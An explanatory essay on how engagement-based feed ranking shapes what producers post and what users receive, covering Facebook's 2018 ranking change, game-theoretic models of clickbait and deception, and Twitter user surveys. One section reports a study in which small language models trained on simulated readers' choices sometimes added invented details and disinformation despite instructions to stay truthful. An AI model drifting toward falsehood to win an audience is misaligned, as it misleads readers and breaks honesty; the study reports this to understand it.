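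The holdout evidence suggests that the change did users little good or harm, but it leaves out the effects of producers changing what they post. A holdout compares two groups of users who get different rankings of the same pool of posts. A Polish party that turned negative did so for all its followers, including those in the holdout, because it couldn't write separate posts for them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the new ranking made users 0.5% more satisfied by showing them more posts from friends, but angrier posts from publishers made everyone 2% less satisfied. The comparison would show a 0.5% gain, even though all users were worse off than before the change. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers report effects of ranking that experiments on individual users don't capture.

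Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in summer 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. This fits the idea that the posts themselves had got worse, although users could have had other reasons to be dissatisfied with Facebook that year. The surveys are consistent with the holdout result because they measured perceived change over time, while the holdout compared two groups at the same time.

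### Facebook's defence

Frances Haugen, the former employee who had disclosed the documents, testified to Congress in October 2021. Zuckerberg then defended the change in a note to staff, published as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*. He argued that a company focused on profit would not have chosen to show fewer viral videos, knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook. He also wrote that advertisers don't want their adverts next to angry content. In a statement published in CBS News' *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*, the company said that polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that it was falling in some countries where Facebook use had increased.

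Zuckerberg's point about time spent is weaker than it looks, because the company was also worried about falling engagement and losing users. The change made commercial sense if it kept people coming back, even for shorter visits. Reports also disagree on whether time spent fell. Hagey and Horwitz report that it did, as Facebook had predicted, but Metz describes a 2019 internal note that lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose.

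Facebook has a stronger defence against the claim that it set out to make people angry. Nothing in the documents that Hagey and Horwitz or Metz describe shows that it did, and memos reported some benefits, such as more trustworthy posts from close friends. But Facebook's own researchers mainly criticised the points system because publishers and political parties had found a way to exploit it, which could happen whatever the company intended. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, more or less conceded this when he told the *Journal* that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of". He said Facebook had a team to find and limit such problems. How far the company let that team go is a fairer test of its priorities than its aims in January 2018.

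### The later adjustments

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts through long chains of reshares. The team then focused on a part of the ranking that boosted posts if people further down such a chain were likely to share or comment on them. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

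Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further. According to an employee's notes of an April 2020 briefing, he was open to testing a broader change, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The points system, created to measure meaningful interaction, had become a reason not to fix the ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook went further in 2021 and removed all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares for political posts. If the earlier weights had made parties more negative, the parties should have become less negative after the change, and researchers could check this by counting posts.

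The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking also gave emoji reactions, including "angry", five times the weight of likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* called the story misleading because the extra weight applied to all the new reactions. The Cato Institute added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts.

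Both objections are correct about the total effect, but a producer cares about which reactions a post can provoke. A political party may find it easier to get 1,000 more people to press "angry" than "love", in which case equal weights still favour an attack. Facebook eventually lowered "angry" to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero. The change was probably modest for producers, because comments had been worth much more than reactions. Facebook stopped counting deleted and single-character comments at about the same time, but Metz mentions no discount for angry comments.

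### Feedback to individual users

Ordinary users get the same kind of feedback as publishers, although few of them run deliberate tests. Facebook considered how users respond to this feedback when it chose its ranking weights in 2017. It looked at experiments in which some people's posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many more posts those people would write.

Feedback can also influence what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users who received more likes and retweets when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it again later. In two experiments with 240 participants in total, positive feedback for outrage also led people to express more of it. The experiments matter because the Twitter data alone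 can't rule out other causes. A political scandal, for example, could make a user angry for weeks and make angry tweets popular over the same period.

People also learned from those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, users responded less to the feedback on their own tweets, probably because they could already see what was normal there. A ranking can affect both kinds of learning, because it influences how many people see an outraged post and can give feedback on it, and how much of other people's outrage each user sees. Outrage already tends to have an advantage on Twitter. Cunningham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which each additional "moral-emotional" word made a message 12% more likely to be shared.

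### Language models trained to win an audience

It is hard to tell whether human producers meant to mislead or just kept doing what worked. A language model can go through the same kind of selection without any commercial or political motive of its own. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, learn from an audience's choices. They ran the experiment with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

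In the social media version, a language model wrote pairs of posts about each of 1,024 news articles. Another language model played 20 readers with different personalities, who chose the post they preferred from each pair. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning posts. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles, and another language model checked the posts for disinformation. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

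The best-known result comes from Qwen trained with the readers' comments. Its posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its posts that the checker flagged as disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. The false details could be small. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

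With the same method, Llama's posts also became more popular, but the share that was flagged fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described only by traits such as age, education and income, instead of by personal biographies. The table gives all eight results for social media.

| Model | Trained on | Description of readers | Wins against untrained version | Relative change in flagged posts |
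|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Winning posts | Biography | 55.4% | +139% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and comments | Biography | 57.5% | +189% |
| Llama | Winning posts | Biography | 52.8% | −15% |
| Llama | Winning posts and comments | Biography | 52.4% | −29% |
| Qwen | Winning posts | Demographic traits | 52.4% | −12% |
| Qwen | Winning posts and comments | Demographic traits | 55.7% | +77% |
| Llama | Winning posts | Demographic traits | 55.1% | −25% |
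| Llama | Winning posts and comments | Demographic traits | 55.8% | −3% |

All eight trained models won more often than before, but false content increased in only three and fell in the other five. Selection for popularity can therefore increase falsehood even when nobody asks for it, but it often doesn't. The result seems to depend on which model writes the posts and who reads them. Populist language in the election messages, however, rose for both models with both kinds of readers.

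The share of posts the checker flags is also somewhat uncertain. El and Zou compared its verdicts with human judgements on 20 social media posts and found two disagreements. Twenty posts is a small sample for judging a checker that flags between 2% and 8% of posts.

A simulated audience can't show how people in a real feed would respond. Unlike real users, the simulated readers had to choose one of two posts. They couldn't scroll past both, look up the death toll, recognise a source that had misled them before or read a friend's correction in the comments. As El and Zou acknowledge, real users might punish invented details, which would reduce a model's reward for producing them. The simulated readers may also have preferred posts that resembled their own writing style.

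El and Zou tested one of their models, a trained Llama, on people. The participants preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its result with simulated customers. This suggests that simulated customers can predict which sales pitches people will like. The test didn't include news posts, so it doesn't show whether people reward false ones.

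## What does game theory predict when producers compete for engagement?

Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no player would gain by changing only their own. In a feed, the equilibrium is the mix of posts that remains once producers have adapted to the ranking and to each other. Holdout experiments can't reveal this mix. Game-theoretic models are too simple to forecast how much clickbait a feed will contain, but researchers can use them to trace which results depend on which assumptions.

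### Gaming a classifier

Strategic classification is the study of how people change their features to get a better result from a model that classifies them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players, a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier. The Contestant sees it and can then spend money or effort to change his features before the Jury judges him. The Jury wants to judge him as he was before the change. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which is a good predictor of success at school. Once parents know the rule, they can fill an attic with unread books.

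The Jury can allow for this if it knows what the changes cost. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 books to get a child in (the figures are invented). If the pass mark is 100, children from every home with 50 or more books get in. If it is 150, only children from homes that started with at least 100 get in, because other parents would have to buy more than 50. The school then admits the pupils it wanted, but some of their parents have had to buy books only to reach the pass mark.

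Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal classifier when costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do for books. For arbitrary costs, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when they assumed only a little gaming.

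A post gets the top slot in a feed by outscoring the others, so how much a producer needs to game the ranking depends on how much everyone else does. This differs from a school that can accept every pupil who reaches 150, because only one post can come first. A producer who copies a rival's teasing headline gives the rival a reason to tease more. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) models something closer to this situation by letting one person's manipulation affect another's result. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the resulting game has a single equilibrium that a computer can find efficiently.

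Producers can also get more engagement by making better posts. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes improvement from gaming by whether the effort changes something that causes the outcome. A student who studies more improves their results at school, but owning books without reading them has no such effect. A model of a feed needs to include both kinds of effort, since ranking by clicks can reward a better article as well as a more teasing headline.

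### Quality and gaming in one contest

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, put both kinds of effort into a contest for one slot. Each producer makes one item and chooses how much quality and how much gaming to put into it. Users like quality and dislike gaming, but both raise engagement, and gaming is the cheaper way to do it. The platform knows how much gaming each user will tolerate. It sets aside any item that the user would rather skip and shows the one with the highest engagement among the rest. Being shown is worth 1 to a producer, so:

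producer's payoff = chance of being shown − cost of making the item

In the simplest version, the other quantities are:

engagement = quality + gaming

cost = quality + (price of gaming × gaming)

benefit to the user = baseline + quality − (gaming ÷ tolerance)

The price of gaming is between 0 and 1, so a unit of gaming takes less effort than a unit of quality. The baseline is what a user gets from an item that took no effort. On Twitter, quality might be time spent checking facts, and gaming might be a few sensational words that provoke people into retweeting with a comment.

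Producers incur their costs even if the platform shows someone else's item, so none will spend more than 1. A rival could beat any fixed recipe with slightly more effort, so in equilibrium producers choose at random from a range of recipes.

The table gives the equilibrium for two producers when every user has a baseline of 1 and a tolerance of 1. The figures are averages for the item the user sees, calculated from the formulas of Immorlica and colleagues.

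| Feed ranks by | Price of gaming | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

**Quality and gaming rise together.** A producer who wants more engagement adds gaming first, because it is cheaper than quality. With the values in the table, users will accept gaming of up to 1 in an item with no quality. Beyond that, they skip the item unless its quality makes up for the excess, so gaming of 1.2 requires quality of 0.2. Any more quality would be a waste, because the same money would bring more engagement if spent on gaming. The highest-quality items therefore also have the most clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for the case where all users have the same tolerance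 for gaming and gaming costs producers something. If tolerances differ, the pattern holds among the items aimed at each group of users but can fail across the whole feed.

Quality can fall when gaming takes more effort. Producers will put at most 1 unit of effort into an item, and effort that goes into gaming can't go into quality. If gaming takes no effort, the highest-effort items have a quality of 1. If each unit of gaming takes 0.5 units of effort, the highest-effort items contain 1.33 units of gaming, which takes 0.67 units of effort and leaves 0.33 for quality. Half of all items then have no quality at all.

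Immorlica and colleagues conclude from this that publishing a ranking formula may improve the average quality of what users see, because producers can game the feed more easily when they don't have to work out how it ranks content. They therefore encourage platforms to publish their algorithms, as Twitter did in 2023.

The last column of the table is a reason to be cautious about this advice. When the effort required for gaming rises from 0 to 0.5, quality falls sharply, but users end up slightly better off because gaming falls too. In this example, publishing the formula would raise quality but leave users slightly worse off. Easy gaming also raises quality much less if users differ in their tolerance for it. When gaming takes no effort and there are many groups of users whose tolerances are far enough apart, the average quality that users see under engagement ranking can fall close to zero,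 while ranking by quality keeps it at 0.67.

**Ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.** This can't happen if all users have the same tolerance for gaming, and in the table, ranking by engagement does produce the most engagement. But if there are 100 groups with different tolerances, a heavily gamed item loses the less tolerant groups, so each producer has to aim at one group and competes for roughly 1 user in 100. Producers then have reason to invest only about a hundredth as much in quality. Under quality ranking, items contain no gaming and are acceptable to everyone, so producers still compete for the whole audience and invest more in quality.

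Producers can still use gaming to get engagement for low-quality items, but only up to the amount of gaming that users will tolerate. Immorlica and colleagues construct a set of user tolerances for which the engagement from gaming doesn't make up for the lost quality, so the platform gets less engagement when it ranks by engagement than when it ranks by quality. Their proof covers two producers, free gaming and a large number of user groups, and their numerical estimates suggest that two groups are enough. However, ranking by quality would require the platform to know each item's quality, which real platforms can only estimate.

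**Users can do worse than with random recommendations.** Producers competing for engagement add gaming until users are almost ready to skip the item, so users get little or no benefit. If the feed picks at random from the acceptable items, producers have no reason to put effort into quality or gaming, and users get the baseline benefit of 1. This result requires a positive baseline and users with the same tolerance for gaming. In another version of the model, based on watch time and with two groups of users, Immorlica and colleagues find that engagement ranking does better than random choice in some cases and worse in others.

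Random choice would probably do worse in a real feed than in the model, where each producer makes only one item. In a real feed, an operator who posts 1,000 generated images would be 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as a producer who posts one item.

### The check on Twitter data

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and gaming in survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. Each participant answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. Immorlica and colleagues measured gaming by how angry a tweet's author seemed, which participants rated from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. The table shows the rank correlations between anger and likes, where 0 means no link and 1 means that angrier tweets always had more likes.

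| | All tweets | Political | Non-political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised feed | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological feed | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All six correlations are positive but weak, and all except the last are statistically significant. They may be weak because participants used the anger scale differently. In the personalised feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets separately, so some of it probably comes from political tweets being both angrier and more popular than the rest.

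Using likes to measure quality is a bigger problem, because likes are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the correlation would be positive even if nobody had put any effort into quality. The data therefore fit much simpler explanations as well as they fit the model. Expert ratings of accuracy would make a better test, since they don't depend on a tweet's popularity.

### Users who can't judge before they click

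Users in this model know how much they will benefit from an item before they consume it, so they put up with gaming, but it never deceives them and they never regret a click. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always judge an item in advance. For clickbait on YouTube, they suggest a different reading of the model, in which users whose benefit falls below zero leave the platform instead of skipping the item.

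This assumption fits an angry tweet, which users can see in full before they react, but it fits clickbait poorly. If users could see beforehand that an article fell short of its headline, a misleading headline would win clicks only when the article was good enough to make up for it. The prediction that quality and gaming rise together depends on users knowing this in advance, so it may not apply to the worst clickbait. A producer who can hide an article's emptiness until after the click doesn't have to make the article better to compensate for the headline.

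### Honest and dishonest publishers

A model by Tom Cunningham, first author of the workshop paper on ranking signals, starts from this deception. A reader sees one headline and decides whether to click. The headline's appeal, s, is how much the story would be worth to the reader if it were true. A false story is worth nothing. Honest publishers are limited to the appeal the truth allows, while dishonest publishers can invent a headline with any appeal. Readers know that some headlines are false, and they are more likely to click the more they expect to get from the story.

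Dishonest publishers want clicks, so they start with the most appealing headlines. As more of them do this, readers trust such headlines less and click less often. Some dishonest publishers then get more clicks with slightly less appealing headlines. This continues until every level of appeal they use has the same click rate, which means readers expect the same value, κ (kappa), from all of those headlines.

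To find out how many false headlines there are at each level, let f_H(s) be the density of honest headlines with appeal s and f_D(s) the density of dishonest ones. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest publishers, a headline with appeal s is true with probability f_H(s) ÷ (f_H(s) + f_D(s)). The expected value of clicking is s times that probability, and it must equal κ wherever dishonest publishers are active:

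s × f_H(s) ÷ (f_H(s) + f_D(s)) = κ

Rearranging gives:

f_D(s) = ((s − κ) ÷ κ) × f_H(s), for s above κ

False headlines do not appear at levels below κ. At those levels, even a headline that readers fully trusted would be worth less than κ to them, so a dishonest publisher would get fewer clicks than at higher levels.

The value of κ depends on how appealing true stories are. If their appeal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, f_H(s) equals 1 throughout that range. The density of false headlines must add up to 1 as well:

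∫ from κ to 1 of ((s − κ) ÷ κ) ds = (1 − κ)² ÷ 2κ = 1

This simplifies to κ² − 4κ + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is κ = 2 − √3, or about 0.27.

A headline with appeal s above κ is therefore true with probability κ ÷ s. If κ is 0.27, that probability is 54% for a headline with an appeal of 0.5 and 27% for one with an appeal of 1. Headlines with an appeal below κ are all true.

Readers in this model already discount each headline by exactly the right amount, but this scepticism doesn't get rid of the false ones. If readers refused to click on the most exciting headlines, dishonest publishers would stop writing them. The exciting headlines that remained would then be true, and readers would have good reason to start clicking again. Scepticism limits how much dishonest publishers gain from exaggerating, but they still gain enough to keep doing it. Readers could get rid of false headlines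 only if they could tell a true headline from an equally appealing false one.

Scepticism also hurts honest publishers. A true story with an appeal of 1 gets only as many clicks as a true story with an appeal of 0.27, because readers can't distinguish it from invented stories.

If the feed ranks by click rate, headlines with an appeal above 0.27 come first, and only 42% of them are true, while all the headlines below them are true. Readers still expect more value from the top group, since a 27% chance of a remarkable story is worth more to them than a certain but boring one. Engagement can therefore be a useful guide to what readers get from a feed even when it is a poor guide to what is true. Readers would benefit further if the ranking also considered truth. This result is less unfavorable to engagement than that of Immorlica and colleagues, in whose model users can end up with nothing.

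The model probably understates the harm from false stories. In the model, a reader loses nothing by believing one, although someone who acts on false medical news can lose a great deal. Readers in the model also know exactly how common lies are at each level of appeal, whereas many real users are probably too trusting. But a better-informed reader could consider a publisher's reputation as well as a story's appeal, and a newspaper that tricks its subscribers loses some of them. Feeds weaken this check by showing people posts from pages they don't know.

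*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) describes two possible outcomes when readers' caution changes over time. In one, falling quality makes the audience choosier, which makes good work worthwhile again, and quality moves in cycles. In the other, low-quality content and undemanding audiences take over. The outcome depends most on whether people can still tell good items from bad ones, and less on how good the content was at the start. The rewards for good content must also justify the extra effort of making it. Better detection by readers would therefore help more than general suspicion, which fits the result from Cunningham's model.

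### Ranking by popularity

*Crowding Out the Truth?* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2022) shows how a ranking could favour inaccurate news even if no publisher tried to game it. In its model, each news item reports a fixed estimate of some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and each user has an estimate too. Both sets of estimates follow a bell curve centred on the truth.

Users arrive one after another and see the items in order of popularity. Each user clicks on one item, and higher-placed items are more likely to be clicked. In the simulations, other things equal, moving up one place makes an item 1.25 times as likely to be clicked, so the top item in a list of 20 is nearly 70 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. After reading, a user may like or share the item if it is close to their own view. A click adds 1 to the item's popularity, and a like or share adds an extra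 amount that the platform chooses.

The effect of this extra weight depends on who likes and shares. If all users are equally willing to do so, most likes go to items near the truth, because most users' views are near the truth. More weight on likes then moves accurate items up the ranking. But if people with extreme views are more willing to like and share, the most-liked items are some distance from the truth on either side. These items move up, and later users click on them because they are at the top, so items near the truth get fewer clicks.

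In the simulations, misinformation is the average distance between the truth and the item a user clicks on. Polarisation is the gap between the average item clicked on by users on one side and the average item clicked on by users on the other.

| Who likes and shares | Extra weight on likes and shares | Misinformation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Everyone equally | 100 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
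| Mostly people with extreme views | 0 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Mostly people with extreme views | 100 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

A distance of 2.4 is about what users would get by picking items at random. Likes and shares can therefore make the feed considerably better or worse than random selection. Engagement rises in both cases, so a platform that looked only at engagement couldn't tell the two apart.

Germano and colleagues think the second case is more realistic for politics. They cite data from Bakshy, Messing and Adamic on more than 10 million American Facebook users, in which people at the political extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the political news. The data showed no such pattern for sport, entertainment or travel. If this is right, the same ranking weight on shares could be harmless for football but harmful for elections.

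Personalising the ranking, so that each side's clicks count for more in its own feed, also raises engagement and polarisation in the model. It has little effect on misinformation, because users mostly swap one side's inaccurate items for the other's.

A model without strategic producers can't show how they would respond. But if items some distance from the truth get the most traffic, a publisher who can choose what to write has a reason to write more of them, and probably would.

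### The Italian evidence

Germano and colleagues tested the prediction about polarisation using Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which gave more weight to likes and shares. They used Ipsos opinion surveys from Italy, covering June 2017 to June 2018, to compare people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not, before and after January 2018. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change among the internet users could be an effect of the new ranking.

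In a sample of 25,690 people, the share of internet users who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by 5.1 percentage points relative to the comparison group after January 2018. Across the whole sample, that share was 36%. A measure of warmth towards one's own side and hostility towards the other rose by 0.073, from an average of 1.29. The text of *Crowding Out the Truth?* describes both effects as around one standard deviation, but its tables show effects about a tenth that size.

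The surveys didn't measure Facebook use, so internet use served as a proxy. That is reasonable for Italy, where nearly 80% of internet users were on Facebook, but internet use also includes everything else people read online. Italy held a general election in March 2018. The results hold after excluding January to March, but this removes only the campaign, not the following months of argument about who should govern. If people who follow politics online reacted more strongly to the election than others, their reaction would look like an effect of Facebook.

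The surveys also can't separate the model's explanation from a change in what producers posted. If Italian parties became more negative to suit the new ranking, as a Polish party said it had, people who saw their posts might have moved away from the centre even if everyone had been equally likely to share. The Italian results are modest evidence that the ranking change made some people more extreme. They provide little evidence about misinformation, which the surveys didn't measure.

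### When content costs less to make

Production costs matter in all these contests, and generative AI has lowered them, though not necessarily equally for good and bad content. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) models a market in which AI makes up a larger share of the cost of low-quality content than of high-quality content, so cheaper AI reduces the cost of low-quality content more. In its baseline settings, AI has a weight of 0.65 in producing low-quality content and 0.35 in producing high-quality content. If these were shares of total cost and producers kept the same mix of AI and human work, halving the price of AI would make low-quality content about a third cheaper and high-quality content about a sixth cheaper.

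The result depends almost entirely on the assumed shares. They are plausible when comparing a page of surreal pictures with an investigation that requires interviews. They would be less plausible if AI became good at the expensive parts of reporting, such as searching records and checking claims, because good articles could then gain as much as bad ones.

Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, looks at variety and leaves aside differences in quality. Each creator can pay to make one item by hand on a subject they like, or use a free generator. The generator produces items at random from a mix of subjects that doesn't match what users want. Nobody can tell generated items from handmade ones.

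Suppose half of users want cats and half want local history, but 90% of the generator's output is about cats. In one version of the model, the engagement on each subject is the square root of the product of its share of users and its share of items. If the items matched the users, total engagement would be 1. If everyone used the generator, it would be √(0.5 × 0.9) + √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.89. The platform would lose 11% of its engagement, even though every item is as well made as before, because too many items are about cats and too few are about local history.

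Each history item would then earn three times as much as a cat item because it has far less competition. Some people would go back to writing about history by hand, but only until the extra income no longer covered the cost. Niche subjects therefore survive but have too little content, which reduces both engagement and the platform's profit. Chaimanowong argues that the platform could gain by paying some creators more, without having to detect which items are generated.

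Creators in this model can't direct the generator, although real operators can ask it for local history as easily as for cats. Chaimanowong justifies this assumption by saying that directing the generator well takes extra effort. Each creator also makes at most one item, so the model doesn't cover operators who post thousands.

Other models give mixed results, according to Chaimanowong's review. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that free generators attract so many low-quality creators that high-quality ones leave, and that platforms should charge for the tools. Gao, Wang and Huang (2025) find that generators can improve content quality while reducing creativity and overall welfare.

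*Why Slop Matters* (2026) defends cheap content, arguing that people want more content than humans can supply and that some subjects interest too few people to repay the cost of handmade work. An item that costs almost nothing can be worth making for a small audience even if it isn't very good. Whether cheap generation leaves niche audiences with less content or more depends largely on how easily creators can direct the generator, which has probably become easier as the tools have improved.

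Greater variety doesn't help with deception, however. Cunningham's model assumed one dishonest headline for every honest one, and easier generation could change that ratio. With four dishonest headlines for every honest one, the same calculation gives a κ of about 0.10, so the most appealing headlines are true only one time in ten. Readers would also click less on honest stories with equally appealing headlines, so honest publishers would lose traffic even if they had changed nothing.

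## How far does engagement diverge from what benefits users?

Some platform engineers argue that ranking a feed by engagement gives users what they want. They say that someone who clicks on celebrity gossip every day has shown a taste for it, and that it would be paternalistic to show them something more worthwhile. Economists call this idea revealed preference, meaning that people's choices show what they want. Critics reply that a click may come from impulse or deception. A person may scroll until one in the morning and wish they had stopped at eleven, or open an article because its headline was misleading.

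Impulse and deception are separate problems. Angry tweets don't mislead users about what they contain, so a user who regrets reading them has a problem with impulse. People can also learn over time to distrust a page that keeps tricking them, but they often keep a habit even when they know it is bad.

### How more use can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the user of a feed to a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest would rather have it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to refill it.

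Their model gives each user two selves, one impulsive and one that thinks ahead. The platform is well-meaning, since it wants users to benefit, but it can observe only how long they stay. Three properties of the content determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the thoughtful self, while that self is still interested.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the thoughtful self is still interested.
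- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self want another one, so that the user goes on without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Each item also takes up time that the user could have spent on something else, worth W. A visit has two phases. The first lasts until the thoughtful self has had enough, which takes 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second phase, the impulsive self keeps scrolling for another p ÷ (1 − p) items on average. These bring no benefit and each costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

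items seen = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app. The table applies the formulas to invented values, with W equal to 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items seen | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest longer | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
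| More moreish | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees a visit of 14 items in both the second and third rows, although the user benefits seven times as much in one as in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, visits peak at 15 items, where the user's benefit is zero. Making the content any more moreish than that causes the user to quit.

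More moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If v rises steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user's benefit peaks at 6, when p is 0.5 and a visit lasts 11 items. Visits can grow to almost 19 items, but by then the benefit has fallen to zero. A platform that lengthens visits would at first help its users and later harm them, and it couldn't tell from session lengths alone when to stop.

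The model shows that use and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It covers impulsive use but not deception, because it assumes users know what a visit brings on average. It also counts only the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. Someone who thinks idle pleasure matters too would set the benefit in the third row above 1.

Tracking retention would reveal this problem only late, because a user whose benefit has fallen from 5 to 1 still comes back every day. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media for a time did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. These results suggest that some users get little benefit, but they don't show whether the ranking is the cause.

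### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Hostile posts tend to get more engagement. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Twitter in which users shared posts about the opposing political side roughly twice as often as posts about their own. But this engagement could reflect what users want, since they may follow hostile accounts on purpose.

For each of 806 US users, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the first ten tweets in the personalised timeline with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension copied the personalised timeline without showing it to the user. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, so they couldn't tell which timeline a tweet came from. The data come from 11–27 February 2023. People could take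 part once in each of four waves, which probably explains the larger number of 1,730 in the version of the data that Immorlica and colleagues used.

The table shows how the personalised timeline differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings varied within the chronological timeline.

| Tweets | What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
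| All | Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| All | Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| All | Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| All | Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Political | Anger expressed by the author | +0.75 |
| Political | Anger felt by the reader | +0.37 |
| Political | Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Political | Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
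| Political | Wanting to see tweets like this | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that the average personalised tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. On the same assumption, users wanted the average personalised political tweet less than they wanted about 57% of the chronological political ones. These conversions are rough because users could choose from only a few answers.

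Users slightly preferred the personalised tweets overall, but for politics the ranking selected tweets they wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the personalised timeline, so time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, at least for political tweets.

Milli and colleagues planned these comparisons in advance, and GPT-4, a language model, gave broadly similar ratings of the tweets' content. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also had to rate every tweet, including ones they might have scrolled past. Twitter's ranking mixes in strangers' posts, while the chronological timeline showed only posts from accounts the user followed, so some of the difference may come from adding strangers' posts rather than from ranking by engagement.

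### Ranking the same tweets by what users wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline for each person. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets the person had rated as 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to see them, then kept the top ten. They had not planned this analysis in advance. Tweets in the new timelines expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in Twitter's ranking.

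Almost all of the reduction in hostility, however, came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. The proportion of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same. The timelines also became less partisan mainly because they had fewer tweets from the other side. Users were getting more of what they said they wanted, which included agreement with their own views.

This doesn't show that people reject all views from the other side, because the 20 tweets may have included few polite ones. Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the 20. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, hostility fell considerably without an increase in agreeable content. There were only three main scores, so many tweets must have been tied, and the platform would have had a lot of room to reduce hostility without going against anyone's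 stated wishes.

What people say they want can also differ from what benefits them. They may say they want investigative reporting because it sounds respectable, or say they don't want accurate news because it is unpleasant. When clicks and survey answers disagree, at least one of them is a poor guide to benefit, but telling which requires further evidence. Platforms that use survey answers in ranking face the same problem.

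### Later audits of X and Facebook

Twitter has since become X and replaced its ranking model, so the 2023 results may no longer hold. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compares how often 436 politicians from eight parties posted with how often they appeared in X's default feed. The feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. The paper attributes the overrepresentation of parties at the extremes partly to engagement and partly to unknown factors related to party. If AfD posts got more likes and retweets, a ranking that applied the same formula to every party would still have favoured them.

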